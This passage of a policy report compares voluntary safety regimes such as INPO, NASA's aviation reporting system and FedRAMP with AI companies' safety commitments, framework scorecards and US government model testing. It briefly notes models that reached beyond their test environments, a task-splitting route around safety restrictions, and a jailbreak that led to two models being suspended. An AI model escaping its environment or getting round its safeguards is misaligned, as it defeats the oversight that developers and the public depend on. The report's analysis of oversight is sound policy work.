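INPO officials told the GAO that publication would make staff less candid, and that a utility worried about its reputation would aim to meet the legal requirements rather than exceed them. This is plausible, but the GAO also found that, about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1990, for example, the NRC dropped a draft notice about a type of relief valve because INPO had sent out its own report. The plants knew about the problem, but people living nearby might not have. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

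The auditors found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's inspections in place of its own. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. A good voluntary scheme can therefore lead a regulator to do less, even when the regulator keeps all its powers.

### What INPO did about a failing plant

INPO has no legal authority over its members, so it puts pressure on a utility in stages. Its chief executive talks to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the utility's board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it came out with more authority. INPO's pressure has also led to changes of leadership at utilities and can lead to a shutdown, according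 to the same slides.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a hard test of this approach. According to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA, INPO concluded in December 1985 that the performance of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company, was still getting worse. INPO listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. The following January, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low".

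These private warnings didn't work. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run it safely (NRC, *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart*, 1988). After a tip-off that control room operators were sleeping on the night shift, the NRC found that this had gone on for at least five months (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*). It later proposed fining the company $1.25m, its largest fine until then, and 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). Both reactors stayed shut for more than two years (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*).

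INPO seems to have had more influence after the NRC acted. In January 1988 Pate wrote another letter, about "serious performance problems". The company's president, Austin, forwarded it to the NRC and commented that it raised no new substantive issues (Austin 1988). According to TMIA, Austin resigned five days later, after INPO's criticism had become public.

INPO had identified Peach Bottom as badly run more than a year before the NRC closed it, but couldn't make the company change. The reactors stopped only after the NRC received a tip and issued a legal order. If the NRC had relied on INPO's private letters, operators might have continued sleeping on duty. It would be unfair to judge INPO by its worst known case, but Peach Bottom shows that confidential inspection can identify a problem without getting it fixed.

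INPO's general record looks much better. INPO reports that the median US plant is available to produce more than 93% of its possible output, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near all-time lows. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO admits that it is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level. But these are INPO's own figures, and there are no plants outside the scheme to compare them with. Better equipment and the NRC's rules could explain much of the improvement. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputed the NRC's claim that safety and oversight had improved since Three Mile Island, and pointed to "high priority" safety issues that had been unresolved for nearly 20 years.

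### Aviation workers who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

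The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting programme the next year. But pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA knows a lot about aviation and has no power to punish anybody. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send in reports. NASA's analysts read each one, sometimes call the person who sent it, and then remove names and other identifying details. The FAA sees only the anonymous version. Anyone can search the database of anonymous reports, and NASA also publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter and sends alerts about urgent hazards. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities with names attached.

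The immunity covers only penalties. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule if it learns of the breach another way. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA hasn't found the pilot in breach of its rules in the previous five years.

Suppose a pilot descends too early and radar records it. The FAA already has the evidence, so the pilot loses nothing by reporting and may avoid a suspension. NASA learns why the pilot descended early, which radar can't show. A pilot whose mistake nobody noticed also has a reason to report, in case someone discovers it later.

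The newer Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) works within individual airlines. The airline, the FAA and usually a union each appoint one member of a committee, which reviews employees' reports and has to reach consensus on what to do about them. Employees whose reports the committee accepts might have to retrain, but they avoid punishment. The committee excludes reports involving crimes or deliberate disregard for safety. The regulator sees the reports, and employees rely on an agreement made in advance instead of a neutral recipient.

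Neither programme measures how often mistakes happen. If reports of an error double, pilots may be making it more often or may just be more willing to admit it. We therefore can't tell from the number of reports how many accidents the programmes have prevented, though they clearly give other crews the kind of warning that TWA's pilots never got.

It also matters that the participants are individuals. An airline might prefer to keep a mistake quiet, but its pilots can report it anyway and protect themselves by doing so. Section 3 of the executive order deals only with companies, and the order does not protect an engineer who reports seeing a model break out of a test environment.

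### Security as a condition of selling to the government

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services, meaning computing that federal agencies rent from companies over the internet. It began as guidance from the White House budget office. It soon became a practical requirement for selling these services to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law, as Tillipman recounts. It works roughly like this:

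1. The company classes its service as low, moderate or high impact, according to the damage a breach could do.
2. It writes a plan for meeting the published security requirements for that class.
3. An accredited independent assessor tests the service and reports what works and what doesn't.
4. A federal official reads the evidence and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk.
5. The company keeps scanning for weaknesses, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorization if it falls short.

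The assessor establishes the facts about a service, and only the official can approve it. Separating the roles is useful because they answer different questions: how secure the service is, and whether that is secure enough for the agency. If an assessor finds that a service takes two weeks to patch serious flaws, an agency that stores public maps could reasonably accept that, while one that stores police records could refuse. The company pays the assessor, who may want to be hired again, so the separation also protects against biased assessments. An official who would have to answer for a breach has a reason to read a flattering report sceptically.

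Other agencies can then use the same evidence instead of repeating the tests. But the programme has struggled to keep up with demand, and some agencies have avoided the delays by using unauthorized services, according to the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025).

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) does a similar job for defence contractors. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. The Defense Department put security requirements into its contracts and at first let contractors attest that they met them. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that they hadn't consistently met the requirements. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors must now pass an independent assessment to win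 a contract.

Tillipman notes that industry pressure narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years, but that contractors rarely give up the government as a customer. She expects procurement to harden the AI framework similarly. But Mitch and colleagues report that some small firms find the security rules so expensive that they stop seeking defence work, and that companies with fewer than 50 employees often lack security staff to handle the rules.

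These programmes are good evidence that the government can get companies to do demanding security work without ordering every company to. They are weaker evidence for voluntary schemes, because participation became nearly universal among suppliers only when it was made a condition of sale. That condition also has no effect on a company that doesn't want federal business. A developer of open-weight models, for example, might not care whether agencies can buy them.

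### What the regimes have in common

Mitch and colleagues compared US security regimes in industries such as chemicals, electricity, health care and nuclear power. (Their nuclear case is the NRC, not INPO.) They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They identified four elements that a regime needs, and found that it gets less compliance when any of them is weak:

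- **Leadership and capacity.** Somebody needs the authority, skills and staff to run the scheme. The office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while data breaches rose sharply.
- **Requirements.** Companies need to know what they have to achieve. Detailed rules are easier to follow and enforce, but can turn security into box-ticking. Chemical plants instead had to meet 18 broad objectives, such as deterring theft, and could choose how.
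- **Verification.** Somebody has to check. Health-care companies initially assessed themselves, and when the government started auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The checks can also be poor. Some of the scanning tools that certified companies handling payment cards missed known weaknesses.
- **Enforcement.** Companies need to expect consequences. In practice most regimes rarely punish anyone, and usually give a company time to correct its problems first.

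After a huge blackout in 1965, the American electricity industry set up a body to promote voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't fully comply, and the body had no power to make them. It eventually asked Congress for that power and got it in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

The AI framework is missing at least two of these elements. The developers it tests may not know the requirements, and the order contains no penalty for ignoring what testers find. Outsiders can't judge how good the framework's verification is. Mitch and colleagues wrote before the order existed and focused mainly on protecting AI models from theft and misuse. Even so, they rated cooperation without common enforceable standards low on both security and likely compliance, and high only on sparing companies any burden.

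The researchers' conclusions about particular designs are tentative, because there was too little public data on how secure the companies in each regime were to show which approach works best. They also warn that some features of these regimes were political compromises, so a later regime that copied everything might copy mistakes.

### Confidential findings and a secret standard

Supporters of the framework could point to INPO and ASRS as evidence that secrecy helps a safety programme. But those programmes keep different things secret from different people:

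| | INPO | ASRS | FedRAMP | AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The standard** | Known to members | Public | Public | Secret |
| **What a participant learns** | Its full report and score | Lessons from everyone's reports | The assessor's findings | Whatever officials decide to share |
| **What others learn** | Members get lessons, the public gets nothing | Anyone can read anonymous reports | Agencies see the evidence, the public sees which services have passed | Nothing that the order guarantees |
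| **Who can act on a failure** | The NRC can close the plant | The FAA can suspend a licence | The agency can refuse to buy | Nobody can stop the release under the order |

A nuclear utility knows what the inspectors are looking for but wants to keep its poor results private. Confidentiality protects it from embarrassment, which makes it less reluctant to join and its staff more willing to talk. The AI framework gives developers some of this protection, since the order includes a promise to guard their secrets and officials don't have to say who took part. But the benchmark is classified, so developers can't see the standard either. That may prevent gaming, but it does nothing to encourage candour and makes joining riskier.

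The NSA could combine secrecy with feedback by keeping the benchmark's tasks secret while giving every developer a full private account of what its model did and why that mattered. It could also send all participants anonymous lessons, as INPO and NASA do. For example, if testers found that a model could bypass its safety restrictions by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces, other developers could check for the same flaw without learning whose model had it. Nothing in section 3 prevents this, although a lesson about hacking could be dangerous if it leaked.

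The larger difference is that the nuclear and aviation schemes each had a regulator with independent information watching the same people, which allowed the schemes to be lenient. The NRC had its own inspectors at Peach Bottom, its own sources and the power to close the plant, so it could still act when INPO failed to fix the problem. The FAA can use evidence from radar and witnesses even though it can't use a pilot's confession. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, relied on members to assess themselves and did much worse. The AI framework has a powerful agency doing the testing, but if a developer ignores the results, no other body has both the information and the authority to step in.

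INPO expects its members not to use its information to gain an advantage over each other, and for much of its history few of them competed directly. Frontier developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and staff. An expert might also be able to tell which company an anonymous lesson came from, because hiding a name is much harder among half a dozen developers than among thousands of pilots.

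### Why famous successes mislead

People looking for a model tend to choose a programme they already believe worked. Claims Journal (2010) reported that, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered proposing a self-policing body for oil drilling based on INPO. The commission's final report backed the idea, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear trade group's blog, which welcomed the recommendation. Few commissions would recommend copying Responsible Care as it was in 1996, although it also began after a disaster damaged an industry's reputation.

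An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 20 industries set up schemes to police themselves, and five of them become safer. A researcher studies those five to find out what they did right:

| Feature | Successful schemes that had it (of 5) | Failed schemes that had it (of 15) | Success rate of schemes with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives took part | 5 | 12 | 29% |
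| Ratings affected insurance | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Schemes that tied ratings to insurance nearly always succeeded, whereas those with involved chief executives succeeded 29% of the time, hardly better than the 25% for all 20 schemes. A researcher who studied only the successes would miss this difference and conclude that involving chief executives is essential and insurance is a useful extra.

INPO lists six characteristics that it believes make its approach work, among them the involvement of chief executives, accountability and confidentiality. It may be right, but it had all six together, along with the insurer and the NRC, so we can't tell from its history which ones mattered. Copying only the confidentiality and expecting the same results would be a large risk. The oil-spill commission seems to have understood this, since its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any new body would come on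 top of strong federal regulation.

Failed voluntary schemes are also harder to find. Many disappear without being documented, and others survive in a different form. The electricity industry's voluntary standards, for example, are now mandatory, so a survey of only today's voluntary programmes would miss one that had needed replacing. RAND's comparison is more useful than a single success story because it includes self-assessments that auditors later found to be wrong. Even so, the researchers chose regimes that had been built and documented.

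## Scored reviews of AI companies' voluntary commitments

AI companies have been making voluntary safety commitments to governments since 2023. Researchers have scored the companies in detail on whether they kept their promises and on what their written safety policies commit them to. These scores are more direct evidence than comparisons with the chemical and nuclear industries, but most of them depend on what the companies choose to publish.

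### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 the Biden administration met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the companies' request, it then held another meeting on cybersecurity threats, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Those four companies signed a set of voluntary commitments in July, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory the following year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

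The three-page document contained eight commitments. Some called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time.

In 2025 a team of researchers published scores for all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, worth one point each:

| Commitment | What companies promised | Points available | Average score |
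|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can and can't do, and how to use them | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risks | Support research on safety, privacy and protecting children | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangers | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Have testers try to make models do harmful things | 3 | 35% |
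| Society's challenges | Help with problems such as climate change and cancer | 3 | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Weight security | Protect model weights from thieves and disloyal staff | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection did. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest with their colleagues. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, which also makes it hard for a company to know whether it has kept a promise to "protect children".

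OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

That average overstates how well the companies did. Half of them got all four watermarking points, as many points as Apple earned in total, even though they made no audio or image models. Every company also got a point for reporting what its models could do, which most would have done anyway to attract customers.

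### Weight security and the problem of silence

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the commitment closest to the purpose of the US framework. A thief who copies the weights of a model gets its hacking abilities without waiting for any review. The researchers looked for cybersecurity practices that covered the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could reach the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points, and most companies got none. (The summary of the results gives an average of 17%. The full table gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23%.)

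A company that scores zero has published nothing relevant, but it might still have good security. Suppose that 12 of the 16 companies protect their weights well, but only four of those explain how. The other 12 companies all score zero, and anyone who took that as a sign of bad security would be wrong about the eight that are secure.

Companies have a decent reason to disclose little, because a detailed account of their defences could help an attacker. Some signatories barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But at least one company had published something on each of the three questions, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

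Scoring from published evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. They were stricter about companies' own claims. Salesforce said it had met the commitment on third-party reporting by paying people who find bugs, but it got no point because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

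Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. (The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also cover tests after release, according to Axios.)

We can't tell from these scores whether the commitments had any additional effect, because the researchers scored only companies that had signed. Selection bias probably also explains some of the differences among signatories. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September ones 45%, although both groups had at least 15 months to publish something. The researchers suspect that the earlier group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The forum might have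 helped its members by publishing advice on keeping such commitments, but its members also include most of the largest developers, which have more staff to write safety documents.

The researchers recommended more precise wording, commitments tailored to what each company does, and regular public reports on what each has done. Anthropic already had a web page that matched each of its commitments with the actions it had taken. A page like that gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the company did what it lists.

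### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the large American developers, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China (now called Z.ai), Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. A few others signed later.

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, which is a company's own policy for dealing with catastrophic risks from its models. (This is separate from the US framework for government reviews.) A typical safety framework names dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks or helping to make biological weapons. It sets thresholds for them and describes the precautions the company will take when a model crosses one.

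*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported that twelve companies had published a safety framework by late 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had promised to publish one but had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung, which also signed in Seoul, are on neither list.

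At least two of the six companies still hadn't published a safety framework by June 2026. In its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full safety framework. It asked the same of Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that never signed the commitments.

Two-thirds is a respectable rate for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. But publishing a document is about the easiest promise to keep and for outsiders to check, so what the document contains matters more than whether it was published.

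### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 100% for an exemplary one. A firm promise ("we will") earned more than a possibility ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

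| | Median company | Best company | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding risks** | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| **Measuring risks and setting limits** | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| **Reducing risks** | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| **Governance** | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| **Overall** | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column gives the scores of a hypothetical company that copied the best policy on every criterion. On governance, for instance, G42 scored 90% for its formal risk committee, OpenAI 90% for an advisory group that reviews dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic 75% for having an executive responsible for its policy. The hypothetical company would score 75% for governance overall, while no real company reached 50%.

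Some company has already made each of these promises in writing, so the others can't easily claim that such promises are impossible. But a promise is easier to make if a company never expects to build a model that triggers it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability, and they suggest that such companies may face less pressure to keep their commitments. SaferAI also helped G42 write its safety framework, which came third overall with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

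Low scores on governance are harder to excuse than low scores on measuring risk. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades. But nobody has yet worked out a good way to measure how likely a model is to cause a disaster, so even a willing company would struggle to get full marks for measuring risk.

The companies promised very little outside checking of their security. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive way for outsiders to verify that they protected model weights well enough, and each scored 25%. OpenAI required independent security audits for models with "High" capability but gave no details for "Critical", its most dangerous category. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

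Companies also leave many of the important decisions to management. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to release a model, one of the better results. But OpenAI's leaders can decide without the advisory group, and most companies qualify serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate", which make the promise impossible to break.

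### Promises that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their safety frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which allowed a comparison:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| **xAI: outside testing** | Outsiders will test its safeguards | It "may" show outside testers unredacted documents |
| **xAI: emergencies** | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" them |
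| **Google DeepMind: safety case** | It "will be updated" through further testing | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| **Google DeepMind: hacking ability** | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |

(A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough.)

xAI's thresholds are a more worrying example. Its draft policy had specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose scores on tests of hacking ability exceeded them, and the final policy in August left the thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, despite a commitment to share its evaluations.

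Two companies are too few to establish a trend, and a less specific revision may still be an improvement, since a company might have learned that it set a threshold badly. Google DeepMind's policy also covered more kinds of risk, including models that manipulate people, than its competitors' policies did, and the Future of Life Institute counted this as progress. But neither company clearly justified these changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

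Some of these documents now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1m each time they violate it. This should make companies more careful to keep their commitments. It also gives them a reason to promise less, since a company can avoid a fine by changing "will" to "may". Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

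### The 2026 grades

The newest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, which uses evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades:

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
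| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four had lower scores in the later one and one had a higher score. These changes may overstate how much the companies' behaviour worsened, because each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The top of the ranking is more convincing, because Anthropic and OpenAI also led when other researchers, using different methods, scored companies on the White House commitments and on their safety frameworks.

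That agreement has limits because all three exercises reward disclosure. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey the institute uses to supplement public information. Those four also ranked lowest. A company might not answer because it has little to report, but not answering would lower a careful company's grade too. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's approach doesn't suit how it develops models. Mistral releases open-weight models, which it can't withdraw. That objection has some force for controls after release, but less for the absence of the safety framework that Mistral promised in Seoul.

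The institute also has strong opinions about the companies it grades. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said they "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Someone less worried about superintelligence might give higher marks for the same evidence, particularly on existential safety, where no company scored above a D+.

Publicity about scores may change behaviour a little. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time in the December edition. Their answers increase disclosure but do not necessarily improve safety.

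### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

According to the July index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic's revision attracted the most attention because the company has tended to score highest on safety.

In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to pause. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it had eased the restrictions to avoid slowing its development.

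The argument from competition is serious. If a careful company stops and its rivals continue, the rivals reach the same capabilities a little later, perhaps with worse safeguards, and the careful company loses customers and influence for nothing. The race model of Han and colleagues, in which a pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, is also a reason to prefer conditional pledges.

The experts on the index's panel were not persuaded. They described the companies' retreat as moving the goalposts and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies had promised to release new systems only with appropriate safety measures, and now planned to release them even if that was demonstrably unsafe. Critics can also point out that Anthropic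 knew about competition when it made the pledge. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so it does very little for the public if the company drops it at that point.

The condition that replaced the pledge commits a company to pause only if it has a clear lead. This protects the company from falling behind but does little to end a close race, when companies are under most pressure to cut corners. Suppose three companies with dangerous models are level, and each has adopted this condition. None of them will pause, even if all three would prefer to stop together. If each had instead promised to pause when the other two did, they could all stop. Each company also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

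Anthropic does deserve credit for how it made the change. Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public explanation with the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind, and say Anthropic's example shows that companies can revise more transparently. Their score of 34% for Anthropic is for the May 2025 version, which still contained the pledge. The July index, which came after the revision, still gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework, partly because the framework commits the company to outside audits.

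Anthropic rewrote its policy rather than breaking its pledge to pause. It was entitled to do so and needed no approval from a regulator or court. The US framework carries the same risk, because a developer that has promised to give the government its models can withdraw just as easily. Developers are most likely to want to withdraw when a rival is about to release a better model.

### The White House Accord

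On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Each company committed to four layers of oversight. They cover several of the things that the companies' safety frameworks were missing in 2025, as a comparison with the nearest scores from Stelling and colleagues shows:

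| Layer in the Accord | Nearest scores in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking, biological and chemical risks | Reducing risks: from 5% (xAI) to 41% (Anthropic) |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Internal audit: Anthropic 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, the other three 0% |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | External audit: Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% |
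| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed | Board committee: OpenAI 90%, Anthropic 25%, the other four 10% or less |

If all six companies did this properly, the additional effect could be large, especially at Meta, xAI and Google. It would be smaller at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they had already promised some of this.

The first layer also requires companies to ensure that their models don't accidentally break into other systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. This requirement makes the Accord broader than the US framework in one useful way, since it applies to models during training.

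However, the Accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but for now each can decide what its auditor examines. Companies also pay their own assessors under FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, but there an official can refuse to approve the service. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. If the reports go no further, outsiders, like the researchers who scored the 2023 commitments, won't be able to tell whether a company has done nothing or has acted without disclosing it.

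Companies face no penalty for ignoring the Accord. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The text acknowledges that the measures might eventually become laws or regulations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, but companies have little reason to fear regulation from a president who argues for self-policing. The Accord could also make a law less likely. In the experiments with voters, activists and officials, voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when the whole industry had joined, and all five American companies in the July index signed the Accord.

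## Who has taken part in the US framework, and under what pressure

The signatories of the White House Accord are public, but neither the government nor the developers have to say who has joined the framework. Most public information about who takes part comes from older testing agreements, press reports of a closed meeting in August 2026 and a few remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The evidence about pressure on developers is better. In June a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models.

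### Testing agreements from before the order

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the centre now called CAISI test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and the centre renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major US frontier lab now took part in voluntary testing before release, though its list of five labs omits Meta.

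On paper, the testers get deep access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what an attacker who bypassed them could do with the model. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. So the government could already run classified tests on unreleased models a month before Trump signed the order. The framework mainly adds the NSA director's designation and the head start for trusted partners.

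By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST didn't break the number down by company or model, so it's unclear whether the centre tested many models or tested a few repeatedly. NIST also didn't report what developers had fixed as a result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency.

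The centre published some of its work, including evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

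Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its findings on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack*, 2026).

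### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to direct Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including foreign employees working in the United States. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations, and Fable 5 was essentially the same model with added safeguards for public use. The department had just learned, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, that users might be able to get around those safeguards, and it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

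Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026), the department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days, a defined set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. The government didn't disclose its security concern at the time. Later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its restrictions in a limited set of cases.

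Also on June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

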